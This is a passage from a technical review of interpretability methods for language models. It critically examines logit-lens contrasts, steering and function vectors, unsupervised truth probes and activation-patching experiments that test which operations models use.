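Nearly all of "is" has gone, because it made up almost the whole length of both states. But "place" and "money", which had equal weights, now have unequal ones. Neither order is simply correct. Tuomi subtracts the raw states and reports that the model's final normalization left the top five tokens unchanged. This is more reassuring for closely matched prompts, whose hidden states have similar lengths, than for loosely matched ones.

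A harder problem is a difference that no token expresses. If we add 5·x to A in the worked example, where x is at right angles to all three token directions, this becomes the largest difference between the prompts, but the list of tokens doesn't change. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so practically no direction is at right angles to every token. But a difference can still be spread so thinly over thousands of tokens that none stands out.

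This may be common in middle layers. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues that models "mostly operate off the token axis". It compares what one middle-layer component passes on with what a later component responds to. When the unembedding was used to describe the first component's output, the correlation was −0.02, as if the two had no connection. The paper proposes using each layer's own representation of each token instead. Tuomi ran into the same limit in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A probe could tell a hot dog from a cold dog at a position where the subtraction put no food word in the top ten. A meaningless list is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, as with the ordinary logit lens.

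### The same distinction in five networks

If the tokens in a contrast were a direct record of a computation, training the same model again should produce much the same tokens. Tuomi checked this with five versions of Pythia-410M, a small open model. The versions shared an architecture, tokenizer and training data, and differed only in the random seed, which sets the numbers a network starts from. Each version processed four contrasts: a wonderful film against a terrible one, hot metal against cold, tomorrow against yesterday, and French against Japanese.

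The top-ten lists had an average overlap of 0.08 (the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either), so two lists typically shared one or two tokens. For the film, one network gave "capturing" and "relaxation" and another gave "tail" and "tails". But in all 20 combinations of network and contrast, the difference gave words for the right concept higher scores than words for its opposite. Tuomi concludes that the networks share the distinction but not the tokens that express it, and advises researchers to test a distinction with known words instead of trusting whichever tokens rank highest.

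The advice is sound, but the 20 out of 20 result is weaker than it looks, because three of the four contrasts compare positions with different current tokens, such as "hot" and "cold", which Tuomi warns against. A hidden state just above "hot" may favour words about heat only because the model has just read "hot". Only the film sentences end in the same word. The control is therefore good evidence that the networks share some distinctions between words, but much weaker evidence that they share a computation hidden behind a common answer.

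Tuomi also chose all the pairs by hand, published the most illustrative of several hundred readings, and judged by eye whether a list of tokens made sense. The largest model tested was Phi-2, which is small by current standards. We don't yet know how often a carefully designed pair gives a readable result, or whether it does so in large models.

### Logit differences

Researchers had been subtracting answers in other ways for years. The simplest is the logit difference, which compares two tokens in one hidden state, where contrastive projection compares two hidden states:

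logit(a) − logit(b) = (u_a − u_b) · h

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) uses the logit difference to measure how strongly a model favours a behaviour when "(A)" stands for the behaviour and "(B)" for its opposite. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as the fact that a letter has to come next, cancels out. The difference also equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it doesn't change when a third token takes probability from both. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also scores two options against each other so that the result doesn't depend on which letter stands for which behaviour.

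A logit difference can change without any change in the model's judgement. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) subtracted the unembedding rows of two answer letters to get a vector that contains no information about the question. They added it to hidden states about three quarters of the way through four models. It shifted the choice between the letters 71% as much as a steering vector of the same length made from real examples did. A researcher who saw only the logit difference could have mistaken this for a change in the model's judgement.

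A newer tool, *Sparse Readout Prism*, splits a logit difference into contributions from reusable features of the unembedding, plus an explicit remainder. It gives no explanation if the features reproduce the difference too poorly. The split makes the score easier to understand, but it covers only the final readout, not the layers before it.

### Yes and no

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out whether a model internally treats a statement as true, even when its output is false. They gave each question both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded a hidden state φ for each. The two states differ because one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, they averaged all the "Yes" states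 and all the "No" states separately and subtracted each average from its own group:

φ̃(yes) = φ(yes) − μ_yes

φ̃(no) = φ(no) − μ_no

Every statement in the first group ends in "Yes", so subtracting μ_yes removes the word's constant contribution. Whether a statement is true varies within the group, so that information remains. The researchers then trained a probe, without giving it the correct answers, to assign the two statements in each pair probabilities that add up to 1 and aren't both close to 0.5. On ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias.

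Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of the questions, however arbitrary, can satisfy this training objective perfectly. They also showed this happening in practice with film reviews, each labelled once as positive and once as negative. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. In Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted that opinion.

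All these subtractions assume that what two prompts share adds the same vector to each, which wasn't true of "Banana". The word was in both statements of a pair, so an identical vector would have cancelled in the difference between them. But one of the methods that Farquhar and colleagues tested uses only those differences, and it also found the word. The effect of "Banana" must therefore have depended on the label it followed. Similarly, if a model prepares to say "is" somewhat differently after "capital" than after "currency", a matched-output contrast won't remove all of that preparation.

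*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds a clustering step so that the normalization also removes other prominent properties. That should help with the "banana" and "shed" prompts. But truth may also shape the clusters, in which case the normalization would remove it too.

### Balanced answer letters

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues made steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as flattering the user. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. The steering vector was the average difference between the hidden states at those letters. These states always separate by letter, because the current token differs. From about a third of the way through the layers, they also separated by behaviour.

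Researchers can keep the letters out of the vector by assigning them at random. Let b be the effect of the behaviour and a the difference between "A" and "B". Half the pairs then contribute b + a and the other half b − a, so the average is b.

Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in this way for 40 datasets, along with "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers. The vectors still worked much better when one letter stood for the behaviour than when the other did, and the better letter varied between datasets. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect for almost half the questions. Tan and colleagues point out that more balancing can't solve this, because the data were already balanced. Even when the letters are balanced in the average, the rest of the model may respond to the same vector differently depending on which letter stands for the behaviour.

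Gao and colleagues examined what happens without balancing. They built steering vectors from the hidden state just before the answer, using prompts in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". These vectors also pick up the answer letter because it is the next token, which a matched-output contrast holds fixed. They then changed which letter stood for which label and tested the same vectors. Averaged over four models, the vectors pushed more strongly towards the old letter than towards the old meaning under all five new assignments.

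Averaging vectors from all six possible assignments reduced this preference in every model, and only Mistral still slightly favoured the letter. Balancing is clearly worth doing, but it isn't always necessary. On a different dataset, about whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, even the unbalanced vectors mostly followed the meaning. Cancelling the letters also doesn't show what the remaining vector represents. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) averages over both orders of the options, yet its subtitle is "We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts".

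### Deleting the answer's direction

It might seem simpler to delete the answer than to look for a second prompt that shares it. If û is the answer token's direction, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · û) û

has no component along that direction. In the three-token example, this turns A into 2·place, exactly as we would want. But it works so well only because the directions are at right angles, and a word's direction in a real model may overlap with the concept the word expresses.

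Suppose the direction for " large" is 0.8·c + 0.6·f, where c is the concept of largeness and f is whatever distinguishes this word from its synonyms. Take a hidden state that contains only the concept, 5·c. Deleting the direction for " large" leaves

5·c − 4·(0.8·c + 0.6·f) = 1.8·c − 2.4·f

Almost two thirds of the concept is gone, although the state contained nothing specific to the word. If the model then made mistakes, we couldn't tell whether losing the word or losing the idea had caused them. The overlap is probably real, because Gurnee and colleagues disrupted models' answers by deleting the directions of words, such as "spider", that the models needed for an intermediate step but did not have to output.

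Gao and colleagues removed from their steering vectors the directions that most affected the scores of the answer letters. This reduced the push towards the old letter from 0.215 to 0.002 in probability. The already small push towards the intended meaning also fell, from 0.018 to 0.006. We would expect this if the letters and the meaning shared directions. But they measured the meaning by the letters the model chose, so removing the directions could have lowered that score even if it left the meaning intact.

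Subtraction can remove concepts too. If two prompts both lead to " large", the idea of largeness cancels along with the word. But subtraction removes only the amount the prompts share. Any difference between them along the direction of " large" stays in Δh, whereas deletion would erase it.

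## How can an experiment show that two prompts reach one answer by different operations?

A difference between two prompts' hidden states isn't evidence that the model used different operations, because almost any change to a prompt changes the hidden state. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts practically never give a standard language model the same hidden state at the last position. The paper also tests prompts that lead to the same next token. Some were translation prompts that differed only in writing "Hello -> Bonjour" or "Hello : Bonjour". Others put 10,000 random Wikipedia passages before a request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", which leads to "dog". No two states coincided, even though replacing an arrow with a colon is unlikely to require a different way of translating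 a word. For the "dog" prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.046 apart in the first layer and 6.2 apart in the last.

Comparing the parts of the model that each prompt relies on seems more promising. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can do most of a task without the rest of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) searched for circuits in five Pythia models on a simple copying task, in which the model has to output D after a sequence like A B C D … A B C. The study varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and used different connections, which could easily be mistaken for a second mechanism.

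However, connections that the search found for only one frequency range generally helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on tokens of the same frequency also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that a model has several routes that can do the same job and the search can keep only some of them.

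The researchers' tests might have been too crude to detect two mechanisms. To check, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules. One cue meant "copy from the prompt" and the other meant "ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised pairing". The tests detected the difference in the six models where direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. So circuits can provide evidence of different operations, but only if researchers also test each circuit on the other condition's prompts.

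### Predicting the effect of an intervention

An experiment can distinguish two operations that give the same answer by changing something inside the model that should affect their results differently. For example, 2+2 and 2×2 both equal 4. Suppose we can replace the model's internal representation of the second 2 with that of a 3, after the model has read the prompt but before it has worked out the answer. The answer should become 5 if the model is adding and 6 if it is multiplying. If the model has already finished the calculation by that point, the answer should stay at 4.

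Changing a quantity inside the model tests which function the later layers apply to it. It doesn't show whether they add by a general method or look the sum up in a table, unless the two methods would give different results under some intervention.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used this approach in *Mixing Mechanisms* to study how models look things up in a prompt. One prompt has four clauses, in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, followed by a question about what Tim loves. The model could give the same answer, "tea", by going to the fourth clause, going to the clause that contains "Tim", or following a pointer directly to the word "tea".

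To separate them, the researchers wrote a second prompt in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the hidden state at the last position of this prompt into the run on the first one. The result depends on what the copied state contains:

| Content of the copied state | Predicted answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| "second clause" | jam |
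| "the clause with Ann" | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| nothing used for the lookup | tea |

The experiments found all three mechanisms. When the list had twenty clauses, the small model Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for clauses at the beginning and end. In the middle, position explained only about 20% of its answers, and the name and the pointer became more important. A weighted mixture of all three predicted the model's choices with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

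The patch could also produce "pie" by transferring a finished answer instead of a pointer, because "pie" is the second prompt's answer. The patch that changed "large" to "cold" has the same ambiguity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first. A transferred answer should make the model say "cod", but a pointer should not, because the first prompt contains no "cod" to point to. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the layer just before the lookup, but it did when they patched one layer later. The result at the later layer also rules out the possibility that the model just avoids words that aren't in the prompt.

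*In-Context Algebra* (2025) also uses interventions to check several candidate algorithms for one task, including copying an earlier result and recognising an identity element.

### Holding the sum fixed

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, had used an early version of this reasoning on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They took the output of one attention block or MLP from the run on one sum and inserted it into the run on another. If r is the first sum's answer and r′ the second's, they measured the effect as

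IE = ½ [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ]

where P is a probability before the patch and P\* the same probability after it. At the last position, attention in layers 11–18 and the MLPs around layer 20 had large effects. But either group could have been carrying the operands or the result.

Stolfo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with pairs of sums that have the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. A component that carries only the result should now have little effect, because it carries "32" in both runs, while one that carries the operands should still have an effect. The effect of the MLPs around layer 20 fell dramatically, and the largest remaining MLP effects were in layers 14–18. The pattern of attention effects across layers hardly changed, peaking at layer 13 both times. They concluded that attention brings the operands to the last position, where the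 later MLPs turn them into the result.

The fall by itself is weaker evidence than it seems. When r and r′ are the same and the patch multiplies the answer's probability by k, the formula reduces to

IE = (k − 1)² / 2k

In the second experiment, a 10% rise in probability then gives an effect of about 0.005. In the first, the same rise in P(r) would have given 0.05 even without any change in P(r′). So the second experiment tends to produce smaller numbers for every component. The better evidence is that the ranking of the MLP layers changed while the pattern for attention did not.

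The fixed-result design separates operands from results, but it doesn't separate one operation from another. In another variant, Stolfo and colleagues kept the operands and changed the operator. This also changes the answer. For example, the sum of 11 and 7 is 18, but their product is 77. It would be hard to change the operator while keeping both the operands and the answer fixed, because 2 and 2 are the only positive whole numbers whose sum equals their product.

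Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar division of labour in GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022. They paired problems that differed in one part, such as 78+62 with 78+93 or with 78−62, and swapped the output of one attention layer at a time between them. Removing the information about the plus sign at layer 14 lowered the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%. When they read the same kind of prompt with the logit lens, "+" became a consistent top prediction only at layer 37. The operator therefore affected the answer more than twenty layers before it appeared clearly in the readout.

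In Darade and Thorat (2026), *Represented Is Not Computed*, an intermediate result was easy to read but had no effect along the route where one would expect it. They trained small transformers to give one digit of a number N written in base B. D says which digit is wanted, counting from 0 on the right, and the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 255 in base 16, digits 0 and 1 are both 15. At the position of D, a linear probe could recover the quotient N/B^D almost perfectly, explaining 96% of its variation. It would be natural to conclude that the model computes the quotient there and sends it to the output.

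That account predicts that the answer will change if the output positions read D's position from a run with a different N, B or D, since the quotient depends on all three. If the output positions only read which digit to give, only a different D should matter. In the experiment, changing N or B had no effect on any answer, while changing D gave the other run's answer 99.84% of the time. The models evidently combined the three numbers later, at the output positions, in a way that Darade and Thorat didn't fully work out. These were ten-layer models trained on one task, so we can't infer from the result how a large language model does arithmetic. But it does show that an intermediate result can be readable at exactly the right place without the model passing it on.

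### Swapping an intermediate step

Gurnee and colleagues applied the same test to questions with an unspoken middle step. To exchange "spider" for "ant", they measured how much of each word's Jacobian lens direction, v_spider and v_ant, a hidden state contained. If those amounts are c_spider and c_ant, then the new state is

h′ = h + (c_spider − c_ant)(v_ant − v_spider)

Anything orthogonal to both directions stays the same. The researchers made this change at every position in a range of layers and let the model continue.

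The change from 8 legs to 6 is informative because the swap did not change the question about legs. If the "spider" direction only prepared the model to say "spider", the swap should have pushed it towards saying "ant". We would expect the answer "6" if later layers use the animal represented there to look up the number of legs. The same kind of swap was tested on 50 two-step questions, with a random replacement from the same category each time. It made the predicted answer the most likely one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

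The method also works on plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the readout already showed "fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" made the model write "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

The spider result has another possible explanation. Because spiders are associated with the number 8, the direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8", and the "ant" direction might contain some "6". The swap would then change the answer directly, without the model looking anything up. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves ("8" for "6") and compared the effects of both swaps at different depths. If the first swap worked only by changing the answer directly, both should take effect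 at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This explanation is therefore unlikely to account for the whole effect, though some directions may still contain part of an answer.

A more demanding test applies the same swap to different questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered correctly for China each time. A vector containing only "Beijing" couldn't produce all three answers. It would have to contain all of them, with the question determining which one the model gives, and that is close to saying that the vector represents the country and the question determines the operation.

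The success rate was lower in the full test, which had sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. It failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the part of the hidden state the lens can read, or may represent them along directions that don't match the number tokens. Either way, the method is least reliable for simple arithmetic, which includes the obvious pair to test, 2+2 and 2×2.

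In most of these experiments, the researchers changed the operand but not the operation. One example comes closer to exchanging operations. The model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, learned that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and was then supposed to repeat or switch its choice. The readout showed words like "repeat" when the outcome was happy and "switch" when it was sad, and exchanging them reversed the choice in both cases. But after a history that ends in A, "switch" always means "B". A history ending in B would show whether the researchers had moved a strategy or only a preference for a letter.

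### Words the model uses but doesn't say

If the middle steps lie along word directions, a researcher who deletes those directions to study reasoning may also delete the answer. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position but, to reduce this risk, kept those for any tokens among the model's ten most likely next tokens in a normal run. Removing directions over the widest range of layers still reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to almost zero, but it barely affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgements. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

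The exemption prevents the experiment from deleting the answer itself, but lens directions overlap, so deleting a related word outside the top ten can still remove part of the answer. The effect is probably small compared with the collapse on two-step questions, especially since the model could still do other tasks that need a definite answer.

A further experiment measured how much of the middle step's influence runs through word directions. For each of 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a vector for the unspoken concept without using the lens. They averaged hidden states over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split this vector into a part made of at most 25 lens directions, which typically held 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Then they swapped each part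 separately:

| What they swapped | Trials that gave the predicted new answer |
|---|---|
| The word-aligned part | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word-aligned part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row tests for an indirect effect. Changing the remainder might lead later layers to recompute the new concept and write it along the word directions, where the model could then use it. Holding the word-aligned part fixed prevents this and removes most of the effect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the word-aligned part mediates the reasoning, even though most of the variance lies outside it.

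Swapping the remainder from China to France leaves the word-aligned part still representing China, so the two parts conflict. The 28% therefore shows that the word-aligned part usually determines the answer when they conflict, but the remainder could still matter when they agree. The swap in the last row also restores the old concept at every layer, which makes it even harder for the remainder to change the answer. Still, the word-aligned part has about a tenth of the variance and regularly overrides the rest, so the model depends on it heavily for this kind of question.

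If that is right, separating computation from wording requires distinguishing directions that push the model to say a word now from directions that other parts of the model use on the way to a different word. The same direction can have either role, depending on the prompt. Removing everything that resembles a word would therefore remove some of the computation too. When the model answers the question about legs, for example, "spider" is a word direction and also an operand. This conclusion applies to questions like those in the test, whose middle step usually has a one-word name. It may not apply to computations that the lens doesn't detect, such as Sonnet 4.5's character count for line breaks.

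### Moving an operation to different symbols

Swapping operands shows that the model uses them, but doesn't isolate the operation. The most direct test would transfer the operation from one problem to another where it has to produce a different answer. Copying whole activations doesn't isolate the operation either. Naganna and colleagues, whose work Shan summarises in the study discussed next, copied the activity of certain neurons from successful arithmetic runs into failed runs in another format, such as Python code or word problems. When the two runs had the same operator and operands, this recovered the right answer in more than 97% of additions and subtractions. But the successful run already contained that answer, so the patch may have moved the result rather than the operation.

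Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, designed an experiment that avoids this. It used sixteen items written in three ways: as the numbers 0 to 15, as the letters a to p, and as four-digit binary strings. The operations were going to the next item, going to the previous item, and reflection, which turns item x into item 15 − x. Shan ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same item with two different operations and subtracted the hidden states:

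Δ(x) = h(previous, x) − h(next, x)

Shan then added this difference to the model's hidden state on another item, which used different symbols and was five places further along. For example, Shan added the difference for the number 3 to the hidden state on a prompt asking for the letter after "i". The normal answer is "j", and a transferred "previous" operation should give "h". If the difference had carried the first problem's finished answer, 2, it would have pushed the model towards "c".

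Before looking at the confirmation data, Shan fixed a list of 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations, along with the layers, controls and statistical rules. Shan recorded these choices privately rather than registering them publicly. The controls included random vectors of the same length and the difference between a wrong pair of operations. A combination had to pass on two separate sets of data.

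One of the 36 did. It transferred "previous" in place of "next" between numbers and letters, using a prompt that spelled out the full procedure. The intervention moved the model 55% of the way from the "next" answer to the "previous" answer, measured by their relative log probabilities. Random vectors moved it about 3% of the way, but the wrong pair of operations moved it 29%, so only about half of the effect was specific to the right operation. That specific part was more than twice as large in one direction between numbers and letters as in the other.

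Only one of the 36 combinations succeeded, but most never reached the causal test. The model had to get at least 14 of 16 answers right for each operation and set of symbols, and only six combinations met the requirements in the confirmation data. Three of those six passed there, but two of the three had not passed on the first data set. Shan later obtained the same figures for the successful combination with different software, which checks the implementation but doesn't test another model or new data.

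The result is modest evidence that this model can represent an operation in a form that works with different symbols. The score compares only two answers, "h" and "j" in the example, so a vector that represents "something earlier in the order" could also raise it. Even a genuine transfer might only move an instruction like "give the previous one", which later layers carry out. The same uncertainty applies to function vectors, which researchers extract from examples of a task.

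### The right answer by the wrong route

A successful intervention can also mislead by creating a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a network of three units. The following numbers reproduce the effect. Unit 1 copies the input, but nothing reads it. Unit 2 is always 0, although the output would respond to it. Unit 3 copies the input and really does determine the output:

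output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1) and the output 1. An input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and the output 3. Suppose we patch the first run with the second, but only along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The state becomes (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 3, the same output we would get by patching unit 3. Units 1 and 2 play no part in the normal calculation, but the patch carries part of the difference in unit 1 into unit 2, which activates a dormant route. If we instead replace units 1 and 2 completely, giving (3, 0, 1), the output stays at 1.

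One check is to compare a patch along one direction with a patch of the whole component. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from Makelov and colleagues' language model experiments in which patching one direction in an MLP reduced a logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. But patching a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state at its site, so the comparison isn't decisive. They recommend further checks, such as removing the part of the direction that doesn't influence the rest of the model and seeing whether the effect remains. Wu and colleagues replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful, and disputed how often the illusion occurs in practice.

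In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied both sides of this dispute in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. They first planted hidden routes that stayed inactive on every normal test prompt. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". An optimiser then searched for a direction that would change the answer. On this task, 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on planted routes, except for one type of route that was harder to exploit. Checking whether the altered hidden state looked normal didn't expose these misleading successes, which on this task were often closer to normal states than the genuine ones.

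They then looked for the same problem in unmodified models. They limited each later neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer, and checked how much of the decision survived. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on unusual neuron activity. This is fairly reassuring for simple swaps, since the interventions included average differences applied at up to five times their normal strength. In Qwen2.5-7B, though, about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious when the optimiser had to avoid the most natural directions. The check also detected most planted routes that drove single neurons outside their range, but at most 2.6% of those that used ordinary values in an unusual combination.

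The swaps in Claude are less exposed than a trained patch to the objection that they work through a dormant route, because nobody optimised the Jacobian lens directions for a particular answer. The France-to-China result is also evidence against a dormant route, which would have to supply the right capital, language and continent from one vector. If the same swap had failed, the result would have been much harder to interpret.

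When an intervention removes or changes something in a model, later components may partly compensate, so an important component can seem unnecessary. This self-repair is unlikely to explain why swapping "spider" for "ant" gives "6", since compensation should pull the answer back towards "8". But it may explain some of the 30% of two-step swaps that failed in Sonnet 4.5. In other failures, the model may have recovered the original concept from elsewhere in the hidden state, or it may have memorised the answer and never needed the middle step. So we can't use the failure rate to estimate how often the model answers such questions in a single step. Liu and Chen's check has a related weakness, because limiting the later neurons can also set off compensation and make a decision look more dependent on unusual activity than it was.

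## Does a task vector hold an instruction or a set of likely answers?

A model that reads "hot: cold, up: down, dark:" will usually continue with "light", although the prompt never mentions opposites and the model has to work out the task from the examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) extracted a vector from prompts like this and added it to prompts without any examples. The model then often performed the same task. The vector might contain an instruction, such as "give the opposite". Or it might make a whole class of answers more likely, such as all capital cities, while the rest of the prompt determines which one the model gives.

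### From example prompts to a vector

The simplest way to get such a vector is to subtract one average from another. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, took 15 prompts with correct examples of a task and 15 without examples, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each. The vector for layer l is

v_l = mean(h_l with examples) − mean(h_l without examples)

To steer the model on a new prompt, Nadaf added the vector at the last token with a strength α:

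h′_l = h_l + α v_l

The averages contain little that is specific to any one operand, such as "dark", but they keep both the task and the average of the answers the model was preparing.

Todd and colleagues built function vectors from only certain attention heads. To choose them, they averaged each head's output over correct example prompts, then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the model could no longer infer the task. They put back one head's average output at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. In GPT-J, they kept the ten heads with the largest effects across tasks, which attend mainly to the answers in the examples. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task. Hendel and colleagues' task vector is simpler. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues,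 2025) describes it as the whole hidden state just before the answer, which replaces the corresponding state in a new prompt.

Across six tasks, function vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2. Todd and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer after ten examples. The antonym vector could even override the prompt's wording. When the prompt contained a word followed by "can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave the word's opposite within five tokens in 53% of cases, compared with 2% without the vector.

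### Raising every capital city

When Todd and colleagues applied the unembedding to the vector for capitals, the top tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. Suppose the vector only raises every capital's logit by 5. After "France", the model might give a comma a logit of 9, "Paris" 6 and "Berlin" 2. Adding the vector raises "Paris" to 11 and "Berlin" to 7 while the comma stays at 9, so the model outputs "Paris". This answer is right because the model already gave "Paris" a higher logit than the other capitals after "France", so the vector didn't have to specify any relation between countries and cities.

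This doesn't work for opposites. A list of all the answers to antonym questions contains "large", "small" and "tiny", and raising all three gives the model no reason to prefer "large" to "tiny" after "small". Todd and colleagues make a related argument about shifts between word vectors. If adding v turns "big" into "small", it must also turn "small" into "big":

big + v = small and small + v = big, so 2v = 0

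The shift would have to be zero, so a fixed antonym vector can only work if later layers combine it with the operand in some more complicated way.

To test the answer-list explanation directly, they used optimisation to build new vectors that favoured the same tokens as the function vector. One version matched the probabilities of its top 100 tokens and another matched those of the whole vocabulary. They then compared accuracy on prompts without examples:

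| Task | Function vector | Same top 100 tokens | Same probabilities for all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |

Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors contain necessary information beyond their top tokens. This is convincing for antonyms and French, but for capitals the imitation kept more than half of the effect (with large variation between runs), as we would expect if much of the effect came from a list of capitals. As for the last column, a vector that matched every probability exactly would have to be nearly the original vector, apart from its length, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the vector has dimensions. This imitation's success with antonyms is therefore no evidence for an answer list, and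 its poor result with capitals is odd whether the original vector holds an instruction or a set of likely answers.

Two further results favour an instruction. Function vectors work best in early and middle layers and have almost no effect in late ones, whereas a vector that simply raised answer tokens should work well just before the unembedding. (Hidden states often grow in later layers, so a vector of fixed length may also count for less there.) Todd and colleagues also combined vectors for tasks on lists of words:

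last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

Given a list ending in "Japan, France", the combined vector should make the model answer "Paris". With this vector, GPT-J got 60% of such questions right, compared with 32% when it saw ten examples instead. If the vector held only a list of capitals, it wouldn't favour the capital of the last country, unless the model already favours whichever country comes last. But the same arithmetic got only 7% right when the task was to give the opposite of the last word, so vectors don't combine like this in general.

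### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens on a larger scale. The study covered 12 tasks, including capitals, plurals, Spanish translations and the colours of objects, with eight prompt templates for each. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering counted as successful if it gave more than 10% accuracy. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, it ranked the answer among the top ten tokens in more than 10% of examples.

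| | Steering succeeded | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lens found the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens did not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

When steering and readability didn't match, it was more often because steering worked without a readable answer. Nadaf had expected the opposite, answers that were readable but that steering couldn't produce. With capitals on the base version of Llama, steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy, while the lens never got above 5.6%. Steering accuracy averaged about 67% over the eight templates, so the 88% probably comes from a favourable one. Even when the vectors steered with over 90% accuracy, their top tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode "computational instructions" rather than answers.

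Two stronger readouts tested whether the logit lens had missed the answers. The first was a simplified tuned lens that could only rescale and shift each coordinate, a much weaker correction than the full matrix Belrose and colleagues fitted. It recovered one of 14 cases, a total that doesn't match the ten in the main comparison. The second was a small nonlinear network trained as a probe. It counted as a success only if it beat an identical probe trained on shuffled answers by at least five percentage points.

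The nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the logit lens found 8% of answers and the probe found 91%, compared with 35% for the shuffled control. So in those five cases, the hidden state contained information about the answer in a form the unembedding doesn't pick up.

The five remaining cases are weak evidence that the answer was absent. Three concern colours. There are so few common colours that the shuffled control had the right one in its top ten 88–99% of the time, which left the real probe little or no room to do better. A fourth required the probe to predict one particular synonym for a word that was not in its training data.

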